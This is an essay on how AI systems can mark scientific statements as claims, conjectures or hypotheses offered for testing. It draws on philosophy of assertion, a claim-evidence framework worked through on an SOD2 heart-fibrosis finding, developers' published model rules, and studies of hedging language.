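# How AI systems should mark conjecture apart from claim when they propose scientific hypotheses

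## What separates a claim, a conjecture and a hypothesis offered for testing

A scientific hypothesis is a proposed answer to a question about the world, stated so that evidence can count for or against it. Scientific writing has long-standing ways of separating hypotheses from established results. AI systems based on large language models, which generate text from patterns in their training data, now propose hypotheses in large numbers, often in the same confident prose they use for textbook facts. Readers then have to work out the *status* of each sentence, meaning whether the evidence justifies presenting it as true, as partly supported, or only as something to test. A *mark* is anything in the output that shows this status, such as a word, tag, heading, number or separate field.

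Take a constructed example. Someone asks an AI system how Parkinson's disease arises, and the system answers:

> In Parkinson's disease, neurons that produce dopamine die in the substantia nigra, a part of the midbrain. In many patients the disease starts in the gut and reaches the brain along the vagus nerve. A bacterial enzyme in the small intestine triggers it by cutting the protein alpha-synuclein into fragments that clump together.

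The sentence about dopamine is in any neurology textbook. The gut origin is a serious idea, but the evidence for it is contested. Pathologists have found clumps of alpha-synuclein in the gut nerves of some patients, and some registry studies found less Parkinson's among people who had surgery to cut the vagus nerve. The bacterial enzyme is invented for this example and has no evidence behind it.

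The grammar doesn't show which of these statements is a claim, a conjecture or a hypothesis for testing. A reader could repeat the gut origin to a patient as settled fact, or start screening drugs against the enzyme, which looks the best researched because it is the most specific. Someone who looks up the enzyme and finds nothing may also wrongly stop trusting the sentence about dopamine.

### Three speech acts

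Philosophers use the term *speech act* for what a person does in saying something, such as promising, warning or apologising. The same words can perform different acts. Turri, in *Epistemic Invariantism and Speech Act Contextualism*, gives the example of "You will not speak in class today", which is a prediction if someone has just asked for a prediction and an order if someone has just asked for orders. Claiming is also a speech act, which philosophers call assertion.

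Kent Bach and Robert Harnish drew up an influential taxonomy of speech acts in 1979. They tell acts apart by the attitudes that a speaker expresses. The philosopher Mona Simion, who has worked out a norm for conjecture in detail, takes her definitions from them. Writing *p* for any statement:

| Act | Belief the speaker expresses, and wants the hearer to share | A fitting challenge |
|---|---|---|
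| Claim (assertion) | *p* is true | How do you know? |
| Conjecture | There is reason, but not sufficient reason, to believe *p* | What makes you say that? |
| Tabled hypothesis | The consequences of *p* are worth considering | Why is that one worth the effort? |

Claims, conjectures and hypotheses offered for testing are all what Bach and Harnish call constatives. Most constatives also meet their definition of assertion, but conjecturing and assuming do not, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* (2007) notes.

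Scientists often use "conjecture" and "hypothesis" interchangeably. So did Karl Popper, who used "conjecture" for an idea put forward in order to try to refute it. Simion keeps the two apart for two reasons. First, people respond to them differently. If a colleague says "I conjecture that I will teach epistemology next year" and turns out to have had no reason to think so, others can fairly ask why she said it. They can't make the same complaint about a hypothesis that someone puts forward just to see what follows from it. Second, scientists need both tools. If "conjecture" also covered ideas with no support, researchers would have no short way of telling colleagues that they have some evidence for *p* but not enough. Simion accepts that readers who find this distinction at odds with ordinary usage may treat it as a proposal about how to use the words.

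Turri, following Timothy Williamson, holds that a plain declarative sentence normally counts as an assertion unless the context makes it something else. The constructed answer is therefore misleading because it makes three claims, whatever evidence the system had for each.

### What each act demands of the speaker

The leading account of assertion is Williamson's knowledge norm, which says that one must assert *p* only if one knows *p*. Gaszczyk's *Norms of Speech Acts* lists the three classic observations in its favour. People challenge assertions by asking "How do you know?", which would be an odd question if assertion didn't require knowledge. Sentences of the form "*p*, but I don't know that *p*" sound wrong even though they could be true. And it is improper to tell someone flatly that their lottery ticket lost based only on the odds. Williamson compares the norm to a rule in a game,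 which a player can break while still playing, so an unsupported claim about a bacterial enzyme is still a claim even though it violates the norm.

Alternatives to the knowledge norm include norms of justification, belief and truth. The sentence about the enzyme fails both the knowledge norm and a justification norm. Dang and Bright's work on scientific publishing poses a harder challenge to all these norms. As Gaszczyk reports, they argue that some statements in scientific papers can be proper without being believed, true or justified, because authors may put forward positions for the field to debate. That may well be right about papers that specialists write for one another. But it does little to justify such statements when an AI system answers a stranger's question, since the stranger has no reason to think that a debate is under way.

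Williamson takes the usual view that conjecture has more relaxed evidential norms than assertion. Turri ranks speech acts on a "credibility index" by how much of the speaker's credibility each one stakes, with guessing lowest, followed by conjecturing, asserting and swearing. Acts higher on the index have stricter epistemic requirements, and a blind guess, made when the evidence favours no option, has none. Parts of the order are vague. Turri thinks it unclear, for example, whether a confident conjecture ranks below a qualified assertion, which matters when an AI system can choose among dozens of slightly different wordings.

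Simion accepts that conjecturing *p* takes less evidence for *p* than asserting it. But she denies that this makes conjecture less demanding overall, because a norm can also be strict about the kind of support a speaker has. Her main argument starts from Bach and Harnish's definition of conjecture. Let *q* be the statement "there is reason, but not sufficient reason, to believe *p*". Someone who conjectures *p* expresses the belief that *q* and wants the hearer to believe *q*. This is all it takes to assert *q*, so a conjecture about *p* is an assertion about the evidence for *p*. A norm for one type of act also applies to its subtypes, just as waltzing would require light shoes if dancing did, whatever further rules waltzing had. So if assertion requires knowledge, conjecturing *p* requires knowing *q*.

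Simion then adjusts *q* twice. She replaces "reason" with warrant that favours *p* over its negation by a fair margin, since evidence that makes *p* only slightly more likely than not seems too little. She also replaces "there is" with "one has", because another scientist may have established *p* without the speaker knowing, and that should not make an honest conjecture improper. Her resulting norm is that you should conjecture *p* only if you know that you have warrant, but not sufficient warrant, to believe *p*.

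The key word here is "know", and Simion supports its inclusion with examples of sentences that sound wrong. In one, a speaker conjectures that a patient has the flu and then admits to having no idea what would make anyone think so. A norm that required only more warrant than not would have trouble explaining why this sounds odd, because on most theories a person can have warrant without being able to say what it is. Simion also gives an argument that doesn't depend on the taxonomy. She suggests that conjecturing survives as a practice because hearers learn from it how much evidence the speaker has, and they can keep learning this only if speakers generally know how much they have.

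### Objections to Simion's norm

Simion argues that the norm should have an upper limit, so that too much evidence makes a conjecture improper. The limit may seem unnecessary. It sounds strange to conjecture that a patient has the flu while announcing that one has proof of it, but Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should be as informative as the conversation requires already explains that. Simion replies that a rule of conversation can also be an epistemic norm, and that this one should be, because understatement leaves the hearer with a false belief about how much the speaker knows. She points out that people object when they learn that a speaker knew something and only conjectured it, but nobody feels misled on learning that a speaker who merely asserted something could have guaranteed it.

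The lower limit is harder to settle. If the best of ten mutually exclusive explanations is still less than 50% likely, it is unclear whether one may conjecture it. Simion discusses a similar case, in which a detective's evidence gives the butler a 0.4 probability of guilt and each of the victim's six sons 0.1. She agrees that the detective may conjecture that the butler did it, but says that the permission is practical, because the detective has a contract to find the murderer and cannot simply suspend judgement. On the evidence alone, the butler is more likely innocent than guilty, so conjecturing his guilt would be like conjecturing that a coin with a 0.4 chance of heads will land heads, which nobody should do.

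Work on guessing suggests that Simion's coin is the wrong comparison, because it replaces a "which one?" question with a "yes or no?" question. Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, describe a student, Latif, who is choosing between four law schools, with probabilities of 38% for Yale, 30% for Harvard, 20% for Stanford and 12% for NYU. If the question is where he will go, "Yale" is a fine guess and "not Yale" is a strange one, even though "not Yale" has a 62% chance of being true. If the question is whether he will go to Yale, the natural guess is no. They explain this as a trade-off between being right and being informative, and conclude that whether an answer is permissible depends on the question.

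This does not refute her, since guessing is a weaker act than conjecturing. *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) also shows a problem with it. The best guess about which option is right can contradict the best guess about whether it is that option, and rational inquiry seems to require that the two agree. Still, scientific hypotheses are very often answers to "which one?" questions, and Bach and Harnish's original wording suits them better than Simion's stricter reading. Evidence that raises the probability of one of ten mechanisms from 0.1 to 0.4 is a reason to believe in it, but not a sufficient one. It makes sense to count a hypothesis with that much support as a conjecture, provided that the speaker also gives the question and the rivals, for example by saying that it is the best supported of ten mechanisms but probably still wrong.

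Gaszczyk denies that conjectures are assertions. He argues that if they were, people could lie with them, but someone who conjectures that a suspended social media account will return, while believing that it won't, has not lied, because the commitment is too weak. If he is right, the derivation by way of *q* loses its first step. This would not affect Simion's argument from the purpose of conjecture, or the fact that people criticise groundless conjectures. Someone who conjectures with no evidence may not be lying about *p*, but gives the hearer a false impression of the evidence.

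The dispute over whether conjecture is held to a lower standard than assertion is partly about words, as Simion's distinction between amount and kind of support shows. The access requirement matters much more for AI systems. A speaker who conjectures properly has to know that it has some evidence and that this evidence falls short. A system that puts "possibly" in front of the enzyme sentence because such sentences often begin that way has not met this requirement, even if the word happens to fit. It would need a reliable way to choose its wording based on its evidence, and rules that tie wording to evidence are one way to provide that.

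### Status, probability and worth

The probability that a statement is true cannot replace the distinction between the three acts, even when that probability is very high. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, the chance that a given ticket lost is 99.9999%, but on the knowledge norm a speaker still may not say flatly, from those odds alone, that it did. A ticket holder who was told so would be right to ask whether the draw had taken place.

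The same low probability can also reflect different amounts of evidence. Suppose a chemist has four candidate catalysts and no data to separate them, and gives each a 25% chance of being the best. Another chemist started with a hundred candidates at 1% each, and an experiment has since raised one of them to 25%. The first chemist can only offer a hypothesis for testing, while the second has evidence and can offer a conjecture. A reader deciding what to do next would want to know how each chemist arrived at 25%.

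Worth is a separate matter again. Whether to test an idea depends on what the test costs and what a positive result would bring, as well as on how likely the idea is. In the simplest case, where a true hypothesis always passes its test and a false one brings nothing, a test pays on average when

probability × value if true > cost of the test.

A hypothesis with a 2% chance of being right and a value of $1 million if it is right justifies a test costing up to $20,000. One with a 60% chance and a value of $10,000 does not justify a test costing $7,000. A hypothesis can therefore be more worth testing than another that is much more likely to be right. Simion argues more generally that, depending on what there is to gain or lose, it can be proper to table a hypothesis with no support, but that something close to knowledge may be necessary first if even working out the consequences is very expensive.

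Confusing these scales leads to mistakes. Ranking ideas by how much they deserve a test, without labelling the ranking, may lead readers to think the top idea is the most likely to be true. A system that drops every idea below some probability will discard unlikely ideas that a laboratory would gladly have tested because the tests are cheap.

### Norms for a speaker that may have no beliefs

The definitions so far mention beliefs and intentions, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have any. Williams and Bayne, in *Chatting with Bots* (2024), find weighty reasons both for and against thinking that chatbots make assertions. Butlin and Viebahn, in *AI assertion*, hold that a speaker makes assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents who deal with it can sanction it. They argue that a model with only its initial training on a body of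 text fails the first condition.

AI systems can mark conjecture apart from claim even if it is unsettled whether they can assert anything. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) expresses doubt that present models can assert, but considers a reply on their behalf. Even if their output is only "quasi-assertion" because they lack belief and intention, those attitudes may play no part in how a listener gains knowledge from a message. Passengers learn the same thing from an airport announcement whether an employee or a computer makes it. Readers of the Parkinson's answer will likewise take its sentences as claims whether or not the system can assert, so we can ask whether the evidence available to the system would license a human speaker to assert each one. Simion's norm adapts well to this use because it does not require the speaker to have any belief or degree of confidence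 about *p* itself. It does require speakers to know their own warrant, and the nearest equivalent for a machine is a reliable record of which evidence supports each statement.

It is harder to say who is responsible when a chatbot makes a bad claim. Löhr (2025) argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that treating the chatbot as somebody's proxy does not settle the question, and that we must either deny that chatbots speak or broaden our notion of responsibility. This dispute affects who is to blame for failing to mark a conjecture more than it affects whether the conjecture should have been marked.

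We also can't safely assume that models have learned an evidence-based norm from human text. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested twelve language models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". The models mostly ranked these as people do, as less sensible than ordinary sentences but more sensible than contradictions. They accepted such a sentence much more readily when the speaker was only reading half of it aloud from a worksheet, so they respond to the difference between claiming something and merely saying it.

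The researchers then had the models rate what a fictional speaker, Robin, would be likely to say in various situations. In one, Robin has engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but believes that it isn't. Nearly all the models judged that she could well assert that it is unsafe. Overall, the ratings from three of the four model families fit the rule "assert only what you believe" better than the rule "assert only that for which you have proper justification". These ratings concern a human character, and a model's own scientific writing may follow a different pattern. But a system that followed the belief rule would mark its sentences according to how strongly it believed them, even though their status as claim, conjecture or hypothesis depends on the evidence.

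### Calibration, faithful marking and overmarking

*Calibration* is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often statements made with that confidence are true. If a system marks a thousand statements "80% likely" and about 800 turn out true, it is calibrated at that level. *Faithful marking* matches the system's internal confidence, which researchers measure by, for example, how consistently the system gives the same answer when they ask again. Marking can be faithful even if that internal confidence is inaccurate.

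A system's marking can be faithful or calibrated without being both. Suppose its internal confidence in each of a set of statements is 95%, it writes "almost certainly" before each one, and half are false. The marking is faithful but badly calibrated. Now suppose it writes "70% likely" before every statement in a field where 70% of its statements are true, while its internal confidence varies between 40% and 95%. The marking is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't show the reader which statements the system has more confidence in. Neither property guarantees the right status, since the two chemists with their 25% catalysts could both be calibrated and faithful.

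*Overmarking* is marking well-supported findings as speculative. It makes the mark less informative, even though it can look like harmless modesty. Suppose 40 of 100 statements are well-supported findings and 60 are conjectures or hypotheses offered for testing. If the system marks only those 60 as speculative, the marks separate the two groups perfectly. If it also marks 20 of the findings, a marked statement has a 75% chance of being speculative. If it marks all 100, the chance is 60%, which a reader who knew the overall mix would have assumed without any marks. A disclaimer over the whole Parkinson's answer would have this effect, because it would mark the death of dopamine neurons as speculative along with the statement about the enzyme.

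## Deciding which status a statement has earned

Before a system chooses between "shows", "suggests" and "it would be worth testing whether", it must work out how much its evidence supports. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) treats this as a separate step that comes after a system has proposed a hypothesis, derived consequences from it, tested them and updated its beliefs.

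Deciding a statement's status is a separate step from testing it, because passing a test doesn't settle what researchers can claim. One of Li's examples is Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several AI agents propose and criticise hypotheses. It suggested drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, and some of them acted against leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Researchers can therefore say that these drugs had anti-tumour activity in certain cell lines. They can't say that Co-Scientist discovered new leukaemia treatments, although nothing went wrong with the test.

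### The evidence on SOD2

A result from another system makes a good worked example because its wording is already fairly careful. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu et al., 2025) describes an AI system that takes a dataset and a research objective and spends up to 12 hours analysing data, searching the literature and generating hypotheses. The paper reports new statistical evidence that high blood levels of the protein superoxide dismutase 2 (SOD2) "may causally reduce myocardial fibrosis in humans". Myocardial fibrosis is scarring of the heart muscle.

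The researchers gave Kosmos data linking genetic variants to levels of proteins in the blood and to T1, a measurement from heart MRI scans. T1 rises with scarring, but also when the tissue swells with fluid. Kosmos combined the two sets of data using *Mendelian randomisation*. People get their genetic variants by chance at conception, so variants that raise levels of the protein SOD2 sort people into groups somewhat as a randomised trial would. If people with those variants also have lower T1, the link is unlikely to be explained by differences in diet or income, or by heart disease changing SOD2 levels.

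Kosmos estimated a negative effect (−0.231), meaning that more SOD2 goes with lower T1, with a p-value of about 4 in 10 trillion. The researchers ran the analysis themselves and got −0.258. Each analysis picked out 32 proteins, and 31 were the same. This agreement is good evidence that Kosmos did the calculation properly, but because the researchers used the same data, it isn't evidence that the result holds in other people.

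The causal reading also assumes that the variants affect T1 only by changing SOD2 in the blood. They may well change SOD2 inside heart cells too, and most earlier evidence on the protein comes from mouse studies of what it does inside cells. If SOD2 protects the heart from inside its cells, the level in the blood is only a marker. In both analyses, the probability that a single variant affects both SOD2 levels and T1 is at least 99.99%, but we would expect that whether SOD2 in the blood is a cause or only a marker.

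### How Li's framework works

Li uses "claim" broadly, for anything that a paper or a system's output asserts about a hypothesis, including the modest assertion that someone has proposed it. A claim in this sense has four parts, which Li writes as Claim(*h*, *s*, *b*, *m*):

| Part | Meaning | In the SOD2 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis, *h* | The proposed answer | SOD2 in the blood affects heart fibrosis |
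| Strength, *s* | How much the speaker asserts | A causal reduction, rather than a correlation |
| Boundary, *b* | Where the claim should hold | Humans |
| Modal status, *m* | How firmly the speaker puts it | Possible ("may") |

In practice, strength and modal status are hard to separate. Li's own lists of values for the two share "possible", "supported" and "demonstrated".

Evidence *licenses* a claim if it gives the support that the claim requires. Li writes this as *E* ⊩ *C*, with *E* for the evidence and *C* for the claim. The requirement depends on the field. The support has seven dimensions:

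- how directly the test bears on the claim
- how independent the check was of the system that generated the hypothesis
- whether the result is reproducible
- how large the effect is
- whether the design separates cause from correlation
- whether the result carries over to other settings
- what failed cases or counterexamples there are

Because Li's standard can license a false claim and fail to license a true one, it is closer to a justification norm for assertion than to Williamson's knowledge norm.

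The *claim-evidence gap* measures how far a claim outruns its evidence:

gap = support required − support available.

If the gap is positive, the claim is too strong, and Li calls the shortfall "epistemic debt". A researcher can remove it by collecting more evidence or by changing any of the four parts of the claim.

The *calibration step* takes all the claims that are no stronger than the raw claim, discards those that the evidence doesn't license, and keeps the strongest of the rest. If nothing else survives, Li's fallback is to treat the statement as only a proposal, which is the status of a tabled hypothesis. The step's name is slightly unfortunate, because it doesn't refer to matching confidence to how often statements are true.

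Sometimes no single claim is the strongest that the evidence supports. If another study had examined heart tissue and found less scarring in people with more SOD2, the evidence would support both a non-causal claim about scarring and a causal claim about T1 alone. Neither is weaker than the other, so the writer has to choose one or give both.

For the actual SOD2 statement, the step would change the boundary and the hypothesis but not the word "may". A version that the evidence supports might read: "In a European cohort, genetic variants that raise SOD2 in the blood are associated with lower T1, an MRI measurement that rises with fibrosis. This is some evidence that SOD2 reduces fibrosis." Adding another hedge, as in "may possibly reduce", would have weakened the original sentence but still left out the scan and the cohort.

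Li also wants each licensed claim to come with a *paired non-claim*, which names the stronger conclusion that the evidence does not support.

### The same hypothesis with more and less evidence

The table below applies this to five bodies of evidence on SOD2. Mitchener and colleagues had got as far as the genetic analysis. Other researchers had already reported a correlation between SOD2 and fibrosis, and laboratory experiments to test the proposed mechanism were under way. The replication and the trial are imagined.

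| Evidence | Licensed claim | Paired non-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Literature link: mouse studies of SOD2 inside cells | It is worth testing whether SOD2 in the blood limits heart fibrosis in people. | This does not show that SOD2 levels and fibrosis are related in people. |
| Association: people with more SOD2 have lower T1 | People with more SOD2 tend to have lower T1, an MRI measurement that rises with fibrosis. | This does not show that SOD2 causes the difference. |
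| Genetic causal analysis in one cohort | Genetic evidence from a European cohort suggests that SOD2 lowers T1. | This does not show that the effect exists in other populations, or that SOD2 reduces scarring itself. |
| Replication in another population, using tissue samples | Genetic evidence from two populations suggests that SOD2 reduces heart fibrosis. | This does not show that a treatment that raises SOD2 would help patients. |
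| Randomised trial of a treatment that raises SOD2 | The treatment reduced heart fibrosis in patients like those in the trial. | This does not show that the treatment works through SOD2, or that patients live longer. |

Every sentence in the middle column can be stated as a claim because it goes no further than the evidence. The status of the hypothesis that SOD2 in the blood reduces fibrosis in people changes from row to row. With only the mouse studies, it is a hypothesis for testing. The association makes it a conjecture, and the genetic analysis makes it a better-supported one. If a successful trial added to the genetic evidence, most readers would accept it as a claim, at least for patients like those in the trial. Specialists would probably disagree about its status after the replication, since some regard replicated genetic evidence as enough to assert a cause and others would wait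 for the trial.

Li doesn't explain how to choose the non-claim when there are many stronger conclusions to deny. Most of the non-claims in the table deny roughly the conclusion that the next row would justify, which isn't always useful. A patient who reads about the genetic analysis is more likely to look for an SOD2 supplement than to wonder about other populations. For that reader, the better non-claim would be that nobody has shown that raising SOD2 helps. In general, it seems best to deny the strongest conclusion that the particular reader is likely to draw. "More research is needed" doesn't do this, because it fits all five rows.

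Li also offers a ready-made scale, with seven levels from L0 to L6:

- L0: someone has proposed the hypothesis
- L1: a model or simulation supports it
- L2: a controlled experiment supports it
- L3: independent data or an independent experiment supports it
- L4: the mechanism holds up under intervention
- L5: the regularity holds across conditions
- L6: the finding is ready for practical use

The SOD2 result doesn't fit neatly on this ladder. Kosmos computed it from existing data, which suggests L1, and nobody had replicated it, which rules out L3. But the method is designed to separate cause from correlation, which belongs to L4. Li presents the ladder as a template for each field to adapt. A system that reported only "L1" or "L4" here would mislead its readers. Naming the kind of evidence avoids this and takes a few more words.

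Headings need the same check as sentences. Li distinguishes the literal claim, meaning the exact words, from the implied claim that readers take from a title, figure or press release. The Kosmos paper's section on this result is headed "SOD2 as a driver of myocardial fibrosis in humans". The heading omits the "may", and "driver" suggests that the protein promotes fibrosis, while the analysis suggests that it reduces it.

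### One hypothesis carries several claims

Besides the SOD2 hypothesis itself, the paper contains statements about how the effect works, whether the idea is new and why it matters. Each needs its own status.

Kosmos proposed that a variant in the SOD2 gene disrupts a binding site for miR-222, a small regulatory molecule. Earlier work supports miR-222 binding somewhere in that region, but the researchers found no predicted binding site at the variant's position in current databases. The proposed mechanism is at best a hypothesis to test, and it should not be given the same status as the genetic result reported beside it.

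To call a hypothesis novel is to make a claim about the literature, which a single earlier paper can refute but no search can prove. Mitchener and colleagues call the hypothesis about SOD2 novel because earlier evidence came mainly from the protein's role inside cells in mice. They also classify the result as additional support for existing findings, since the correlation had already been published. Both descriptions can be right if the causal analysis is new and the link between SOD2 and fibrosis is not. Wording that the evidence supports would state what someone searched and what they failed to find there.

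A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic materials, is a more public example of the difference between truth and novelty. A widely repeated claim is that it discovered 43 new materials. Li, taking account of a later correction in *Nature*, says that A-Lab ran an automated workflow that made and characterised target compounds. Establishing how many of them were new requires identifying their structures correctly, comparing them with existing databases and getting an independent review, none of which is needed to make a compound successfully.

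The importance of the SOD2 hypothesis depends on other facts. Fibrosis contributes to heart failure in tens of millions of people, and treatments that target it directly remain elusive, so the hypothesis that SOD2 reduces it would matter a great deal if true. The tiny p-value doesn't add to that importance, because it doesn't measure how much a patient would benefit. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos often mistakes statistical significance for scientific value when it interprets results.

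Testability is usually the easiest of these to claim outright. An AI system only has to name an experiment, the result the hypothesis predicts, and a result that would count against it. The laboratory experiments under way are good evidence that parts of the SOD2 hypothesis are testable, but they are no evidence that those parts are true.

Assigning all these statuses is a lot of work. An average Kosmos report contains three or four discovery narratives with 25 claims each, or 75 to 100 claims. Judging every claim for truth, novelty, importance and testability would take 300 to 400 decisions. Mitchener and colleagues know of no automated method that can reliably tell whether a claim is accurate, novel and significant. A system could reasonably judge only its main hypotheses on all four criteria and give each remaining claim a single status.

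Good records make it easier to decide which status a statement has earned. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes Adam, an early robot scientist that studied yeast genes. Adam stored its competing hypotheses in formal logic, chose experiments to tell them apart and revised the probability of each as results came in. Kosmos keeps a looser kind of record, linking every statement in its reports to code or a publication. Both kinds help meet Simion's requirement that speakers know what warrant they have. But as Li points out, knowing where a claim came from doesn't settle how strong it may be. The SOD2 heading and the SOD2 sentence, for example, differ in strength but trace back to the same analysis.

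### Limits of the framework

Li's quantities are less precise than they look. Nobody has measured how much support a causal claim requires, and the framework has no units for it. Li's primary test compares required and available support on each dimension, and the single number for the gap is only an aid for audits. The difference matters because, in a total, a surplus on one dimension can offset a shortfall on another. Suppose a claim requires 3 points for causal design and 3 for independent checking, and the evidence scores 6 and 1. The total required is 6 and the total available is 7, so the gap is −1 and the claim passes on the total, although it is 2 points short on independent checking.

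The framework is also much better at catching overclaiming than overmarking. The calibration step considers only claims no stronger than the raw one, because Li doesn't want it to strengthen a claim without new evidence. If a system starts with "SOD2 may be worth a look" even though it has the full genetic analysis, the step returns that sentence unchanged and the epistemic debt is zero. Simion's upper limit on conjecture would rule out this kind of understatement. A designer can avoid the problem by always starting from the strongest claim anyone might want to make and working down.

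Fields have different requirements, as Li accepts. In mathematics, a proof that passes a trusted formal checker can establish a theorem without replication. In biology, success in a dish does not justify a claim about patients. In machine learning, a better benchmark score may support a claim about performance on that benchmark without explaining why the method works. Medicine has written down many of its requirements in grading systems such as GRADE, which guideline panels use to rate the quality of evidence. Where a field has no such rules, or its members disagree about them, the framework can show that a dispute is about requirements rather than data, but can't settle the dispute.

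Li suggests that the strength of a check on a statement grows with the product of the check's independence, reliability and contact with the world, so a check that scores close to zero on any one of them is weak overall. A language model that reviews its own hypotheses has little independence, because its judgements are highly correlated with those hypotheses. Li's rule of thumb is sensible, but Li gives no data to show that the three factors multiply.

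The paper's simulation provides no evidence that the framework works. Li invented scores for seven approaches to AI research, including how fast each generates ideas and how well it checks them, and ran the model 128 times over an imaginary decade. Overclaiming was worst with no calibration, milder with imperfect calibration and absent with perfect calibration. The last result was guaranteed because Li defined perfect calibration as never exceeding the licensed level. Li says that the simulation is illustrative and supports no ranking of real systems.

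The checklist is still useful. Asking for the hypothesis, strength, boundary and modal status of the SOD2 sentence showed that a cohort and a proxy measurement were missing. This took some knowledge of genetics but no arithmetic, so a system that applies the checklist without that knowledge could easily miss both omissions.

### What developers' published rules require

Developers of general-purpose models publish rules for their models' behaviour that cover uncertainty in much broader terms. OpenAI revised its rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026 and organised them around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises one of these, honesty and transparency, as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

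The revision leaves more to the model's judgement. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to exercise good judgement in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI also removed most of its detailed guidance on style, and style should now follow users' preferences more closely. This could cause trouble if a model treats the words that mark a statement as conjecture or claim as a matter of style. A user who asks for crisp, confident prose should get shorter sentences, but a conjecture about SOD2 should still be marked as a conjecture. The practical change may be small, since the blogger Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

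An early version of the Model Spec, from May 2024, shows why rules written for ordinary questions fit hypotheses badly. It ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. That ranking is reasonable for a question about the boiling point of ethanol. But most hypotheses worth testing turn out to be wrong, and the ranking puts a carefully marked hypothesis that later fails below giving no answer, so a model that followed it strictly would propose very little.

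Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models also asks them to be calibrated and open about their confidence. Its honesty norms cover sincere assertions, and brainstorming at a user's request doesn't count as lying, so a model can offer hypotheses for consideration without claiming they are true. This exemption works well when someone has asked for ten wild ideas and knows they are speculative. It helps less with a research system like Kosmos, which puts guesses and results in the same report for a reader who never asked for a brainstorm.

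Both companies' rules on uncertainty are mainly about the model's own confidence, so in effect they require faithful marking. None of these passages distinguishes a conjecture from a hypothesis offered for testing, or requires separate statuses for a statement's truth and its novelty. A model could obey them all and still write that SOD2 "may causally reduce" fibrosis without mentioning that the evidence comes from one cohort and an indirect measurement. Models may also fail to follow the rules. OpenAI acknowledges, in a line that KIberblick quotes, that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

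A developer could require a model that proposes a hypothesis to name the kind of evidence behind it, such as a mouse study, a correlation or a trial, and to state the unsupported conclusion that readers are most likely to draw from that evidence. This rule would apply in any field. A general rulebook can't reasonably be expected to set evidence thresholds for cardiology, but specialists could add their own.

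## How scientists mark speculation in words, sections and labels

When an AI system has identified a statement as conjecture, it still has to tell the reader. Scientists mostly do this by choosing their verbs carefully. Some also put speculation in a separate part of the paper, label whole papers as speculative, or use a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. An AI system can copy any of these methods, but scientists have run into problems with each.

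### Hedges and boosters

The linguist George Lakoff introduced the term *hedge* in the 1970s for words that "make things fuzzier". *Intuition-Talk* (Andow, 2017) distinguishes *shields*, which weaken the speaker's commitment to a statement, from *approximators*, which blur its content. In "SOD2 may lower T1", the word "may" is a shield. In "SOD2 lowers T1 somewhat", the word "somewhat" is an approximator, and the writer still claims without reservation that SOD2 lowers T1. Of the two, only shields mark a statement's status. An AI system asked to soften its prose could add "somewhat" and "roughly" throughout and still present every conjecture as a claim. *Boosters*, such as "clearly" and "demonstrate", strengthen the speaker's commitment.

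The linguist Ken Hyland wrote an influential account of hedging in research articles. Kilicoglu and Bergler (2008), in *Recognizing speculative language in biomedical research articles*, used it to build software that finds speculative sentences. They started with 63 hedges, including modal verbs ("may"), verbs of judgement ("suggest"), adverbs ("possibly") and nouns ("possibility"), and expanded them into a dictionary of 190 entries. Writers can also hedge without such words, by mentioning the experimental conditions or admitting that knowledge of the subject is limited.

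A dictionary of hedging words isn't enough to identify speculation, because the same verb can report a fact or a guess. Two of Kilicoglu and Bergler's example sentences contain "indicates that". In one, an empty cell in a table indicates, by the table's convention, that the researchers did not use a particular search query at that stage. In the other, the absence of a protein called Cut from certain fruit-fly cells indicates that signalling by neighbouring cells depends on another protein, D-mib. This is an inference, and it could be wrong even if the observation is right. "Appear" is also ambiguous. It describes something visible when gaps appear in a fly's eye, but it expresses uncertainty when mutations appear to affect fitness.

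Boosters can also turn into hedges, as when "we know" becomes "we do not know". Kilicoglu and Bergler added rules for such patterns and weighted each hedge from 1 to 5. "May" and "might" got a 5, and "could" got a 3 because it has other common uses. On fruit-fly papers, their software found 85% of the speculative sentences, and 85% of the sentences it flagged were speculative. On bioinformatics papers, both figures were 82%.

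An AI system that writes its own sentences has an easier task than this software because it can choose its words. It can avoid "indicates" for conjectures and use a phrase with only one reading, such as "this is some evidence that".

### How common speculation is

Light, Qiu and Srinivasan had four people label sentences from biomedical abstracts as definite, slightly speculative or highly speculative for *The Language of Bioscience* (2004). In the abstracts labelled in full, about 11% of sentences (173 of 1,629) were speculative. Most of the speculation came at the end of the abstracts. In abstracts on gene regulation, 57% of final sentences were speculative, compared with 6% of the sentences before the last two.

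The annotators agreed fairly well on whether a sentence was speculative, but not on how speculative it was. Two of them agreed on the degree for 31 of the 52 gene regulation sentences that both considered speculative, which is about what would be expected by chance. Slightly speculative sentences went just beyond the results, while highly speculative ones made a dramatic leap. This distinction is close to the one between a conjecture and a hypothesis offered for testing. Fifty-two sentences is a small sample, and a panel of specialists might have agreed more often. Still, readers seem able to tell from ordinary scientific wording that a statement goes beyond the evidence, but not how far.

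Full articles may contain more uncertainty than abstracts. Bongelli, Riccioni and colleagues (2019), in *Writers’ uncertainty in scientific and popular biomedical articles*, analysed 80 *British Medical Journal* articles from 1840 to 2007. About 20% of the words belonged to uncertain statements, and more than half of the uncertainty markers were modal verbs such as "may" and "could".

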